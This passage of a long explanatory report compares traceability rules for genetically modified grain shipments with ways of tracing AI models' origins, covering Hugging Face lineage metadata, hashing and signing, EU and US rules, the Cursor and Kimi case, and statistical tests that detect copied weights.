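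Kenya would lose this protection if it started to grow modified maize. Its farmers would then face the documentation costs on their own exports, so the rule would discourage countries from adopting such crops. Bouët and colleagues count that as a penalty, though opponents of modified crops may see it as an advantage. *Implementing Information Requirements for Genetically Modified Commodities Under the Cartagena Protocol* (Gruère and Kimani, 2012), another summary of research with American funding, concluded that a “contains” rule would also make Kenya's import controls more expensive and harder to enforce.

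In the model, every buyer pays the same amount per ton, so the estimates don't reflect the higher cost per ton of testing small cargoes. If a test costs Suriname 25 times as much per ton as it costs a buyer with a full ship, a flat charge understates the burden on Suriname or overstates it for large importers such as Japan.

The Protocol does not settle who pays. Raul Montemayor, an IPC consultant, told The Philippine Star (*Global protocol on biosafety could hurt RP*, 2006) that farmers or producers might bear the cost at first, but consumers would probably absorb it in the end. An importing country could instead pay for the tests from taxes, or charge the importer as China does. Whoever is charged would still pass on part of the cost through prices, so a law requiring exporters to pay does not guarantee that they bear all of it.

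### Tests and cargoes that the Curitiba decision did not cover

All 3,575 cargoes in Kalaitzandonakes's calculation came from the United States or Argentina, so the exemption for non-Parties would have covered them. Bouët and colleagues also add costs to American and Argentine exports and, in half of their scenarios, to exports from Parties to non-Parties.

These costs would arise only if importing Parties wrote the same requirements into their own laws, as Lim and Lim had urged. That was possible, and the European Union already required importers of American grain to identify modified events. The studies' estimates therefore include the cost of many national laws as well as the cost of a decision under the Protocol. If “contains” had applied only to trade between Parties, the total would have been much smaller.

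The Curitiba decision also does not specify how many samples to take or call for exporters to state the amount of modified material. Global Farmer Network was wrong to write that they would have to state it by 2012. Kalaitzandonakes's most expensive option therefore goes beyond anything the Parties had agreed even to consider.

The documents for a “may contain” cargo must already list the events that could be aboard, although Bouët and colleagues describe the option as one under which importers look these up in the Clearing-House. Kalaitzandonakes thought exporters could provide this list with modest changes and costs. The extra cost of “contains” comes from finding out which of the listed events are aboard.

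### One-off costs and soybean premiums

Supporters of stricter documentation can argue that most of the cost comes at the beginning. Governments have to equip laboratories and train inspectors, and exporters have to install samplers and set up databases, but not again for every ship. A laboratory that tests 1,000 cargoes a year can also spread its fixed costs more widely than one that tests 20. On this argument, figures from the first few years would exaggerate the long-term cost per ton.

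This argument works better for testing than for segregation. Testing requires spending on chemicals, reference material and staff every year, but a few hundred dollars per sample is little for a large cargo. Keeping crops apart loses some of the savings from bulk transport with every load. The $1.036 billion in the trade model is also an annual figure, because the economists added a charge to each ton and did not model an initial investment.

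Reliable data were scarce when the Parties made their decision. *Biotechnology in Crop Production and the Biosafety Protocol* (2007), a paper by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), told governments that there was very little information on what these developments would cost. It also cited an analysis in which world markets could adjust without extreme price differences as long as labelling and segregation costs stayed small. In the later trade model, small costs likewise produce small losses.

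The premiums buyers pay for identity-preserved soybeans are also evidence of what separation costs, but they may slightly understate the cost of a national system. According to Global Farmer Network, the IPC study found premiums of 4 to 7 percent of the export price for soybeans free of modified material, close to its estimate of 5 to 9 percent for a full identity preservation system in Brazil. The premiums may be lower because the firms that can separate crops most cheaply enter this market first, while a national system would have to include everyone else.

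But buyers pay the premium to get unmodified beans, whereas a "contains" rule would let exporters ship as many modified beans as they liked, as long as they named them. The premium also has to be high enough to persuade farmers to grow unmodified beans, and it rises when these become scarce. In Kenya in 2009, unmodified maize sold for $80 to $100 a ton more than ordinary maize, a premium of up to a third. Such premiums are a poor guide to the cost of describing modified grain.

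### What better papers are worth to an importer

The trade model adds up the gains and losses of consumers and producers, plus tax revenue, but leaves out the value of knowing what is in a cargo. A rule that raises the cost of trade will nearly always produce a net loss in such a calculation, however useful the information is. The estimated loss therefore cannot show whether the rule would be worth having.

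The economists discussed the benefits of exact documentation but did not measure them. Gruère and Rosegrant called the benefits "largely debatable". In *From "May Contain" to "Does Contain"*, an earlier version of the maize study, Bouët, Gruère and Leroy (2010) wrote that the rule was bound to have no environmental benefits. A year later they wrote that it offered no clear benefit for regulators. Kalaitzandonakes gives a reason to expect little benefit, which is that there was hardly any evidence of actual harm from the modified crops then on the market.

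Even for someone who accepts that reason, an accurate list could be useful because it would save an importing government some tests and some needless refusals. If wrongly refusing a ship costs $1 million, avoiding one refusal would pay for 20-sample tests on 76 cargoes at Kalaitzandonakes's prices. But a disagreement between two laboratories could also lead to a refusal. The net effect depends on how often each of these happens, which none of the studies estimates.

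Kenya would be a good place to look for the benefits of exact documentation. Its grain board wanted maize with no more than 0.1 percent modified material, but in 2010 the country's plant inspectors told a parliamentary committee that 5 of the 11 ships that brought maize to Mombasa in 2008 and 2009 had carried modified maize. A buyer who pays an extra $80 a ton for 25,000 tons of unmodified maize and receives a modified cargo loses $2 million. That buyer can already demand a test in the contract, but a biosafety official has no contract with the exporter, and the benefit to the official would be harder to estimate in dollars.

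## What a copied AI model declares about its origin

An exporter of mixed grain has to pay a laboratory to find out what the shipment contains, but a developer who builds on another company's AI model nearly always knows which file they started from and can name it in one line of text. Many developers do, but the main public website for models does not verify what they write, and European law has only begun to require this disclosure, for a small share of modified models.

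### How one weights file becomes many

An AI model calculates its answers using numbers called weights. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes them as values the model learned during training, which determine how it behaves. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A copy of the file works as well as the original, and anyone who has one can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

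Some developers keep the weights of their models on their own servers and sell access to these "closed-weight" models. Others publish the weights, usually on Hugging Face, a website run by an American company of the same name. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that each model there has its own repository, a folder with a record of every change. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models, though some developers require users to accept a licence first.

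A user can then change the model in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, such as legal contracts, which shifts the weights slightly, so that 0.4137 might become 0.4141. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small file of new ones, which is useless without the original. Quantization compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that 0.4137 might become 0.4. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the 14-gigabyte file to about 3.5 gigabytes. Merging combines models with the same structure, for example by averaging each pair of corresponding weights.

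The user can upload the result under a new name, and someone else can then build on it. In distillation, by contrast, the developer trains a model on another model's outputs and copies no weights. Hugging Face records four relationships between models (fine-tuning, adapters, quantization and merging), and distillation is not one of them.

### Declared parents on Hugging Face

A developer who uploads a derivative model can name its parent, or “base model”, in the metadata. This short block of structured text also gives the licence and language. Most other documentation is in the model card, a page that describes the model's uses, limits and training. The developer writes both and can edit them later, though some training software fills in part of the text.

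Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these declarations to draw family trees of models across the whole site. They downloaded the metadata of all 1.86 million public models, then fetched the model cards one at a time and linked each model to any declared parent.

One of their trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children. Other families on the site reach nearly 40 generations.

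The longer a chain of declarations is, the more likely it is to break. Tracing a fifth-generation model back to the original depends on four declarations. If 5 percent of developers forget to name the parent model, the chance that all four exist is 0.95^4, or 81 percent. For a fortieth-generation model, the chance of a complete chain is 0.95^39, or about 14 percent. The developer at the end of a broken chain may have named their own model's parent correctly, while someone earlier did not.

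About 67 percent of the models had a card, and some 613,000 did not. The median card was 238 words long and the shortest was 11 characters. Missing cards were much more common among models with no recorded relatives. Derivative models had cards more often, but those cards contained less. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, and around 30 percent of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as “automatically generated”.

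The licence differed between parent and child models in about 48,000 of 320,065 links, or 15 percent. Most changes went from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Its most frequent replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard licences with no such conditions.

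Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, since a developer in a hurry is likely to choose Apache or MIT. Not every change breaks the parent model's terms, because a permissive licence often lets developers publish derivatives under different ones. It is hard to justify a change from the Gemma licence to MIT that way. A firm that downloads the child model would see a licence that allows almost any use, while Google's restrictions may still apply.

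The study also measures how similar related models are, by comparing their metadata and model cards rather than their weights. Two models made from the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes models in a consistent direction, and they call the metadata the models' DNA. But metadata accompanies the weights much as an invoice accompanies a shipment of grain. Two developers who use the same training software may get the same labels even if they changed the weights in quite different ways.

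The study's main limit, which Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can include only the relationships developers recorded. They could count missing cards, because every model has a place for one, but they could not count missing parents in the same way. A model with no declared parent may be an original or a copy whose developer said nothing, and the metadata looks the same in both cases.

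### What a hash identifies

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files will practically never share one because there are 2^256 possible hashes, a number with 78 digits.

A small change to the file gives a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of “hello” begins with 2cf24dba, and that of “Hello” begins with 185f8db3. Changing one weight out of 7 billion also produces a hash with no visible connection to the old one. Hashes are therefore very good at detecting damage and tampering. A user who downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one the developer published to check that every bit matches.

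A hash identifies a single file, not the models derived from it. The OECD code for MON 810 still applies when a breeder crosses the plant into a new hybrid, whereas a fine-tuned model has a different hash from its parent. The hash can change even when the weights don't. Many weights files begin with a header that can hold a free-text comment, and editing that comment changes the hash without affecting how the model behaves. Saving the same numbers in another file format also changes the hash.

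A registry of hashes could therefore catch someone who republishes a model unchanged, but the copier can avoid this with almost no effort.

### Signing a model, step by step

A published hash is useful only if the user can trust where they found it. An attacker who replaces the weights on a website might replace the hash as well. A digital signature addresses this by tying the hash to the signer's identity.

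In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group known as OpenSSF, released the first full version of a free tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, who announced it, came from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool can use Sigstore, an existing service for signing software, which saves developers from having to look after secret keys for years. It works roughly like this:

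1. The tool calculates a hash for each of the model's files and puts them all in a list.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links this account to a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
3. The tool signs the list with the private key and then throws the key away. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, so nobody can quietly backdate or remove it.
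4. A user who downloads the model recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the public key.

In the last step, the user also has to state whose signature they expect, because otherwise a valid signature from a stranger would pass. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* include the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. Developers can instead manage their own keys, and OpenSSF uses the same hashing scheme and signature format either way.

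Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) presents a successful check as confirmation that the model is exactly what its creators intended. That is true if the signer created the model. If a developer instead downloads someone else's open-weight model, removes the original signature and signs the files under their own name, the check still succeeds because the files have not changed since that developer signed them. The new signature proves who issued this copy but does not show who trained the model.

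This limit is fair, because the tool was designed for a different problem. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, and the second team needs to know that nobody has tampered with the files on the way. Signing works well for that. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, says NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its own model catalogue. Such a signature lets a buyer confirm that a file comes from NVIDIA, but not what NVIDIA built the model from.

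### Bills of materials and signed family histories

Developers can sign statements about a model as well as the model itself. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes signing as a step towards metadata records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A developer could sign a statement that the model with hash B was fine-tuned from the model with hash A. If the next developer signs a similar statement linking hash C to hash B, a buyer of the model with hash C can trace it back to the model with hash A. The statements make up for the main weakness of hashes for tracing origin, which is that a fine-tuned model's hash has nothing in common with the original's.

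An AI bill of materials puts such information into a standard form. It grew out of the software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a program that lets a firm check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models and datasets. An entry for a fine-tuned model can give its name, version, hash and licence, the data its developer used and the model it descends from. If someone found a hidden fault in the parent, a firm with complete bills could use them to find every product that might have inherited it. European grain traders can trace a faulty soybean event through their records in a similar way.

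The formats include a place to list a model's ancestors, but a developer can sign a bill that names the wrong parent or none at all, and the signature will still be valid. The signature is evidence of who made the false statement, which may discourage companies that have a reputation to lose.

A recipient can check some of these statements by repeating the step they describe. Quantization and simple merging are fixed calculations, so anyone with the parent files, the same software and the same settings can often reproduce the result exactly and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because the recipient would need the same training data in the same order, and even then small differences between machines can change the last digits of the weights.

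| What the copier does | Hash matches the original's | Original developer's signature is still valid | Recipient could repeat the step exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republishes the files unchanged | Yes | Yes, if the copier includes it | Nothing to repeat |
| Edits a comment in the file header | No | No | Yes |
| Quantizes the weights | No | No | Often, with the same software and settings |
| Merges two models | No | No | Often, with both parents and the recipe |
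| Fine-tunes the model | No | No | Rarely |

Repeating a step also requires a declared parent model to start from. If the developer has not named one, the only other evidence is in the model's own weights or behaviour.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market. These models can do many tasks, and include the large language models behind chatbots. Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

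A provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that want to build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers that release their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

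Providers declare a model's origin on forms. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary has a field for any general-purpose model that the provider modified to make the new one. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has a similar field, and another for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash.

A company that modifies someone else's model has these duties only if it counts as a provider itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines give fixed figures to use instead. The one-third threshold indicates how the Commission will apply the Act, but it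 is not part of the Act itself.

Most derivatives on Hugging Face must fall far below it. Suppose a developer trained a model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and someone else fine-tuned all its weights on 10 million more. For a model of a given size, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning took about 1/200,000 of the original compute. Quantizing or merging a model involves little or no training.

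The closer a copy is to the original, the less likely the copier is to have any duty to declare it. A firm that compresses an open model and sells it under a new name seems to have no duties as a provider under Article 53, while one that retrains it using half the original compute has to name the parent model publicly. This is because the rule is meant to decide who should document a new model. The Commission assumed that a lightly modified model already has a provider who has documented it, but that documentation is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which model the copy came from.

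### The American control on weights

The United States treated weights as something to keep from rivals. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The abstract by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the Department of Commerce, describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The rule added these weights to the control list as entry 4E091, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

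Open-weight models were exempt. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger open one. The conditions for approved foreign data centres also stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. A company could have needed a licence to send weights to one customer abroad but not to publish them for everyone. Once weights are public, a licence requirement would not keep them out of a particular country.

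The rule dealt with derivative models more directly than the European Act does. AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes a note that controlled weights produced abroad include fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise modified weights. An approved data centre outside a list of favoured countries needed permission to train a new controlled model, or to fine-tune an existing one if this took more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

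One of the rule's licence exceptions required something like a shipping paper. With each shipment, the exporter had to tell the recipient in writing that it was using the exception. But the heading of the paragraph setting this requirement mentions only chips and the software and technology that go with them, not model weights.

None of this took practical effect, because the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in force because the department had announced its repeal without carrying it out.

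The repeal came on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the rule and notes that nobody had enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal of entry 4E091, the control on weights, which had existed for 22 months. The new rule instead restricts chips and access to large data centres, which are easier to find than a copied file.

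The American government's other recent step was a presidential order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which companies let the government test advanced models before release. Officials do not plan to publish the framework. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, it apparently does not cover open-weight models either. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in August 2026 that they were considering adding them. Such tests would measure what a model can do rather than identify its origin.

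### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation.

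These users had found a name that Cursor had failed to remove. They could not have examined the weights, because Cursor runs Composer 2 on servers and does not publish the weights file. If Cursor had removed the name, it could have kept the origin hidden for longer.

Moonshot wrote from its Kimi account that it was proud that the model provided the foundation, and that Cursor was using it under an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Dataconomy reproduces these posts, along with one in which Lee Robinson of Cursor says the company was following the licence. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss".

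Whether Cursor had a duty to name Kimi is less clear. Moonshot's public licence for K2.5 requires a product that earns more than $20 million a month to display the model's name prominently. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that it was earning over $1 billion a year, or more than $80 million a month. But a private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and Moonshot called this use authorised. Cursor's customers had the best reason to feel misled, since they were not parties to the licence or to any private agreement. Some of them may have had rules about using Chinese models, or have wanted to know how much of the new model was Cursor's own work.

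Robinson answered that last question by saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports a quarter of the pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but his post refers to compute. If the base accounts for one quarter, Cursor used three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had, which is nine times the Commission's one-third threshold. By its own figures, Cursor would count as a provider in Europe and would have to name Kimi K2.5 in its public summary of training data. This duty had applied to new models for seven months when Composer 2 came out, although the Commission could not yet impose fines.

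Outsiders can't easily check the figure, because only Cursor knows how much it spent on its own training. A company in its position would also like the share to look large.

Cursor was more open afterwards. It published a paper on how it made Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor took Kimi's open weights, trained them further on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built from the same Kimi weights. The newsletter writer handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the model's total compute, or about 5.7 times what Moonshot had used to train the base.

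If a cargo is 15 percent MON 810 maize, a laboratory can measure that share. The 15 percent for Composer 2.5 is instead a share of the work that went into the model. All of Cursor's training started from Moonshot's weights, and the percentage does not measure how much that training changed them or how much of Kimi's behaviour is left.

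## Testing whether one model's weights were copied from another

Investigators who have the weights files of two models can often establish almost beyond doubt that the models share an origin, even after a lot of further training. The evidence is weaker if they have only the suspect model's answers. Most of the public disputes of 2026 were about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, and tests on weights can't detect this.

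### Marks that a developer plants in advance

A text watermark is a pattern in what a model writes. In a common design, software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before the model chooses each word, and makes words from the "green" half slightly more likely. In ordinary text, about half the words would be green. The probability that 130 or more of 200 words would be green by chance is less than 1 in 50,000.

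*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that watermarking a model's output does not work for open-weight models. The software that runs the model adds the watermark as it picks each word, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them with software that leaves the watermark out.

Developers can instead put the mark in the weights. Before release, they train the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions, and later they ask a suspect model the same questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for most models and questions, an unmarked model had well below a 10 percent chance of giving the planted answer. Even at 10 percent, an unmarked model would match six or more of ten planted answers about once in 6,800 tries, if the matches are independent.

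This evidence is easy to collect and to explain to a judge. But a developer has to plant the answers before publishing the weights, so the method doesn't work for models that were published without them.

### Why hidden units can change places

An intrinsic fingerprint is a trait that a model has without anyone deliberately adding it. Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University base their tests on the order of a model's hidden units.

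A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has thousands of hidden units, which are intermediate results in the calculation. Suppose the number 3 enters a layer with two units. Unit 1 has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5, so it contributes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30. Unit 2 has weights of 4 and 1, so it contributes 12, and the layer's output is 42. If someone swaps the two units and moves their weights with them, the sum becomes 12 + 30, which is still 42. Real layers do more at each unit, but they perform the same operations on every unit, so the order still doesn't affect the output.

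The order of a model's units is arbitrary and depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves the units in place, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of its parent. If two models started from different random numbers, unit 17 of one resembles unit 17 of the other no more than it resembles unit 950.

The simplest version of the test works like this:

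1. The tester measures how similar the weights of models A and B are, position by position.
2. The tester shuffles A's hidden units at random, which does not change what A does, and measures the similarity again.
3. After 99 such reorderings, the tester ranks the original score among all 100.

If the models are independent, A's real order is another random order, so its score is equally likely to have any rank and has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, so here it is 0.01. With *T* reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*T* + 1).

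This argument depends on assumptions about the training of only one of the two models. A developer that trained its own model in the usual way can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting the other model's supplier.

A faster version gives much smaller p-values. The tester pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B. If one model is derived from the other, most units pair with the unit of the same number. A standard formula gives the probability of pairings this orderly arising by chance, and the tester then combines the results from all the layers.

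Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same structure as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. These form 210 pairs, 69 of them related, and the tests identified every related pair. The faster test gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10^-308 (about the smallest positive number that ordinary software can store) for Llama 2 and its derivative Code Llama, and 0.60 for Llama 2 and the first Llama, which Meta had trained separately. The tests also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

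The team also trained two models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. No test falsely indicated that one was a copy of the other. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

Somebody who disguises a copy can defeat the simple tests, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It also works on models of different sizes. For example, it showed which layers Meta had probably kept when it cut an 8-billion-weight Llama model down to 3 billion weights. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the test's result behaved like a p-value, but there is no proof that it always will.

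A positive result does not show who copied whom. One model may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third. The two could also share only their random starting weights, though this is unlikely between competing companies.

### One suspect, or two million

A p-value of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence against a single model that someone already had reason to suspect, but it is close to useless for searching a large collection. Hugging Face had 1.86 million public models when Laufer and colleagues downloaded its metadata. An investigator who compares one model with 2 million unrelated ones, and treats every p-value of 0.01 or less as a match, can expect 2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 false matches. If the site also holds 100 real relatives and the test finds them all, only about 0.5 percent of the matches are real.

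More reorderings allow a stricter limit.

| Random reorderings | Smallest possible p-value | Expected false matches among 2 million unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 20,000 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 200 |
| 1,999,999 | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| 39,999,999 | 0.000000025 | 0.05 |

With the limit in the last row, the chance of any false match in the whole search is at most 5 percent. Forty million reorderings would take a lot of computation, but the faster test can produce p-values far below this limit from a single comparison.

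The expected numbers are averages, and the actual numbers could vary a lot because models come in families. Fine-tuned models keep their parent's order of units, so if an unrelated base model matches by chance, most of its descendants will probably match too. An investigator could avoid much of this variation by first comparing only base models.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, also calculate p-values from the weights alone. They take the list of numbers that each model stores for every token in its vocabulary and find the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. A plain copy needs hardly any rotation, while the best rotation between unrelated models is random. The score is higher when less rotation is needed, and with 4,096 numbers per token, an exact copy scores 4,096. By their formula, a score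 of 245 already meets the strictest limit in the table, so a copy can change a great deal and still be distinguishable from an unrelated model.

Many other fingerprints give only a similarity score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on 29 pairs of models and lists chance matches in large registries as a problem that needs more study. Even a method that got all 29 pairs right could have an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

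Accusers can also produce false matches on purpose. *SELF* (2025) examined two earlier methods, REEF and HuRef. REEF's scores for unrelated models depended heavily on the tester's choice of input texts. With HuRef, specially chosen inputs made an unrelated Qwen model look like a copy of Llama 2. In a dispute, the two sides should therefore agree on the inputs before the test.

### Testing a model by its answers

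Investigators often cannot get the suspect's weights, as with Cursor's Composer 2. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the replies.

The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and to a candidate parent. The tester excludes prompts with predictable continuations, because nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" with the same word. The tester records only the first token of each reply and counts how often the two models agree. Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the tester also compares the suspect with several control models that are clearly not its parent. The tester reports a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the candidate than with any control.

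Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 500 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is 4.5 standard errors, with a p-value of roughly 0.000004. If the suspect had agreed with the candidate on only 420 prompts, the gap would be less than one standard error and the tester would find no match. The tester also has to tighten the limits to account for the number of controls.

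Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totaling more than 600 models, one of models with 1 to 4 billion weights and the other of smaller, more varied models. In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of real derivatives that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
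|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts finds more derivatives but lowers precision, even though more data should reduce a statistical test's errors. Unlike the independence tests, this test uses a p-value to measure whether the suspect answers more like the candidate than like the controls. With enough prompts, it also detects slight similarities that come from shared training data, which can occur between two medical models even if their developers never exchanged weights.

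The controls therefore have to resemble the candidate. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the more varied collection. When the tester already had a particular parent in mind, precision was close to 100 percent.

These are good results for a test that takes a few thousand short queries. But the largest models in the trial had 4 billion weights, and their developers had no reason to evade the test. A model's answers are also less direct evidence of its origin than its weights are. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-word predictions, Code Llama's were further from those of its parent, Llama 2, than two unrelated models' predictions were.

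*Stemma*, a method from July 2026, also needs only text from the suspect model, but the tester must be able to read the source model's probabilities for each next token. It likewise assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to avoid detection.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how to get an exact p-value without the suspect model's weights. The method uses the random order in which a developer fed texts to its model. Models tend to reproduce texts from late in training better than earlier ones. If the suspect model also reproduces the developer's late texts better, it probably inherited this pattern from the developer's model, because an independent model has no connection to that order. The tester needs the training order, which most companies keep secret, and the tests are fairly expensive. A company could disclose part of the order, such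 as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

### How later changes weaken the evidence

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to hide a model's origin from a weights test. Zhu and colleagues identified Llemma even after it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as were used to train Llama 2. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a different trait, the shape of a statistical distribution calculated from each table of weights. This shape was almost identical in Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a model fine-tuned from it, but clearly different in Llama 2. They conclude that the first and largest stage of training determines most of this shape.

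Planted answers can also survive fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports that a mark encoding the owner's identity kept nearly all its bits after fine-tuning on three datasets.

Pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing weights or whole units, does more damage. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that its planted mark triggered 72 percent of the time after one kind of pruning and less than 30 percent after three others, though the signal was still statistically useful in all four cases. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one method that compares weights found almost no similarity between a pruned model and its parent, while two newer methods remained stable.

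A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. A very low p-value is hard to explain without shared weights, but a high one may mean that the models are independent, that someone has changed the copy heavily, or that the tester used a method unsuited to the change. Heavy changes have drawbacks, since pruning tends to make a model worse, and enough retraining to remove every trace could cost nearly as much as training a new model.

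### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as an open model, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight Alibaba model. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost that the paper's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

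Pangu has 72 billion weights and the Qwen model has 14 billion. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which parts of each layer exist in several versions and the model uses only some of them for each token. A developer can make such a model by upcycling, which means duplicating parts of an ordinary model and training the copies further. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei made Pangu this way from the Qwen model.

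Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O, that help it relate the words in a text to each other. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. This gave them four curves per model, which show how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They put the curves on a common scale and calculated the correlation between two models' curves, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

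The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models of known origin, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from an older Qwen, and found that derived models still had curves similar to those of the models they came from.

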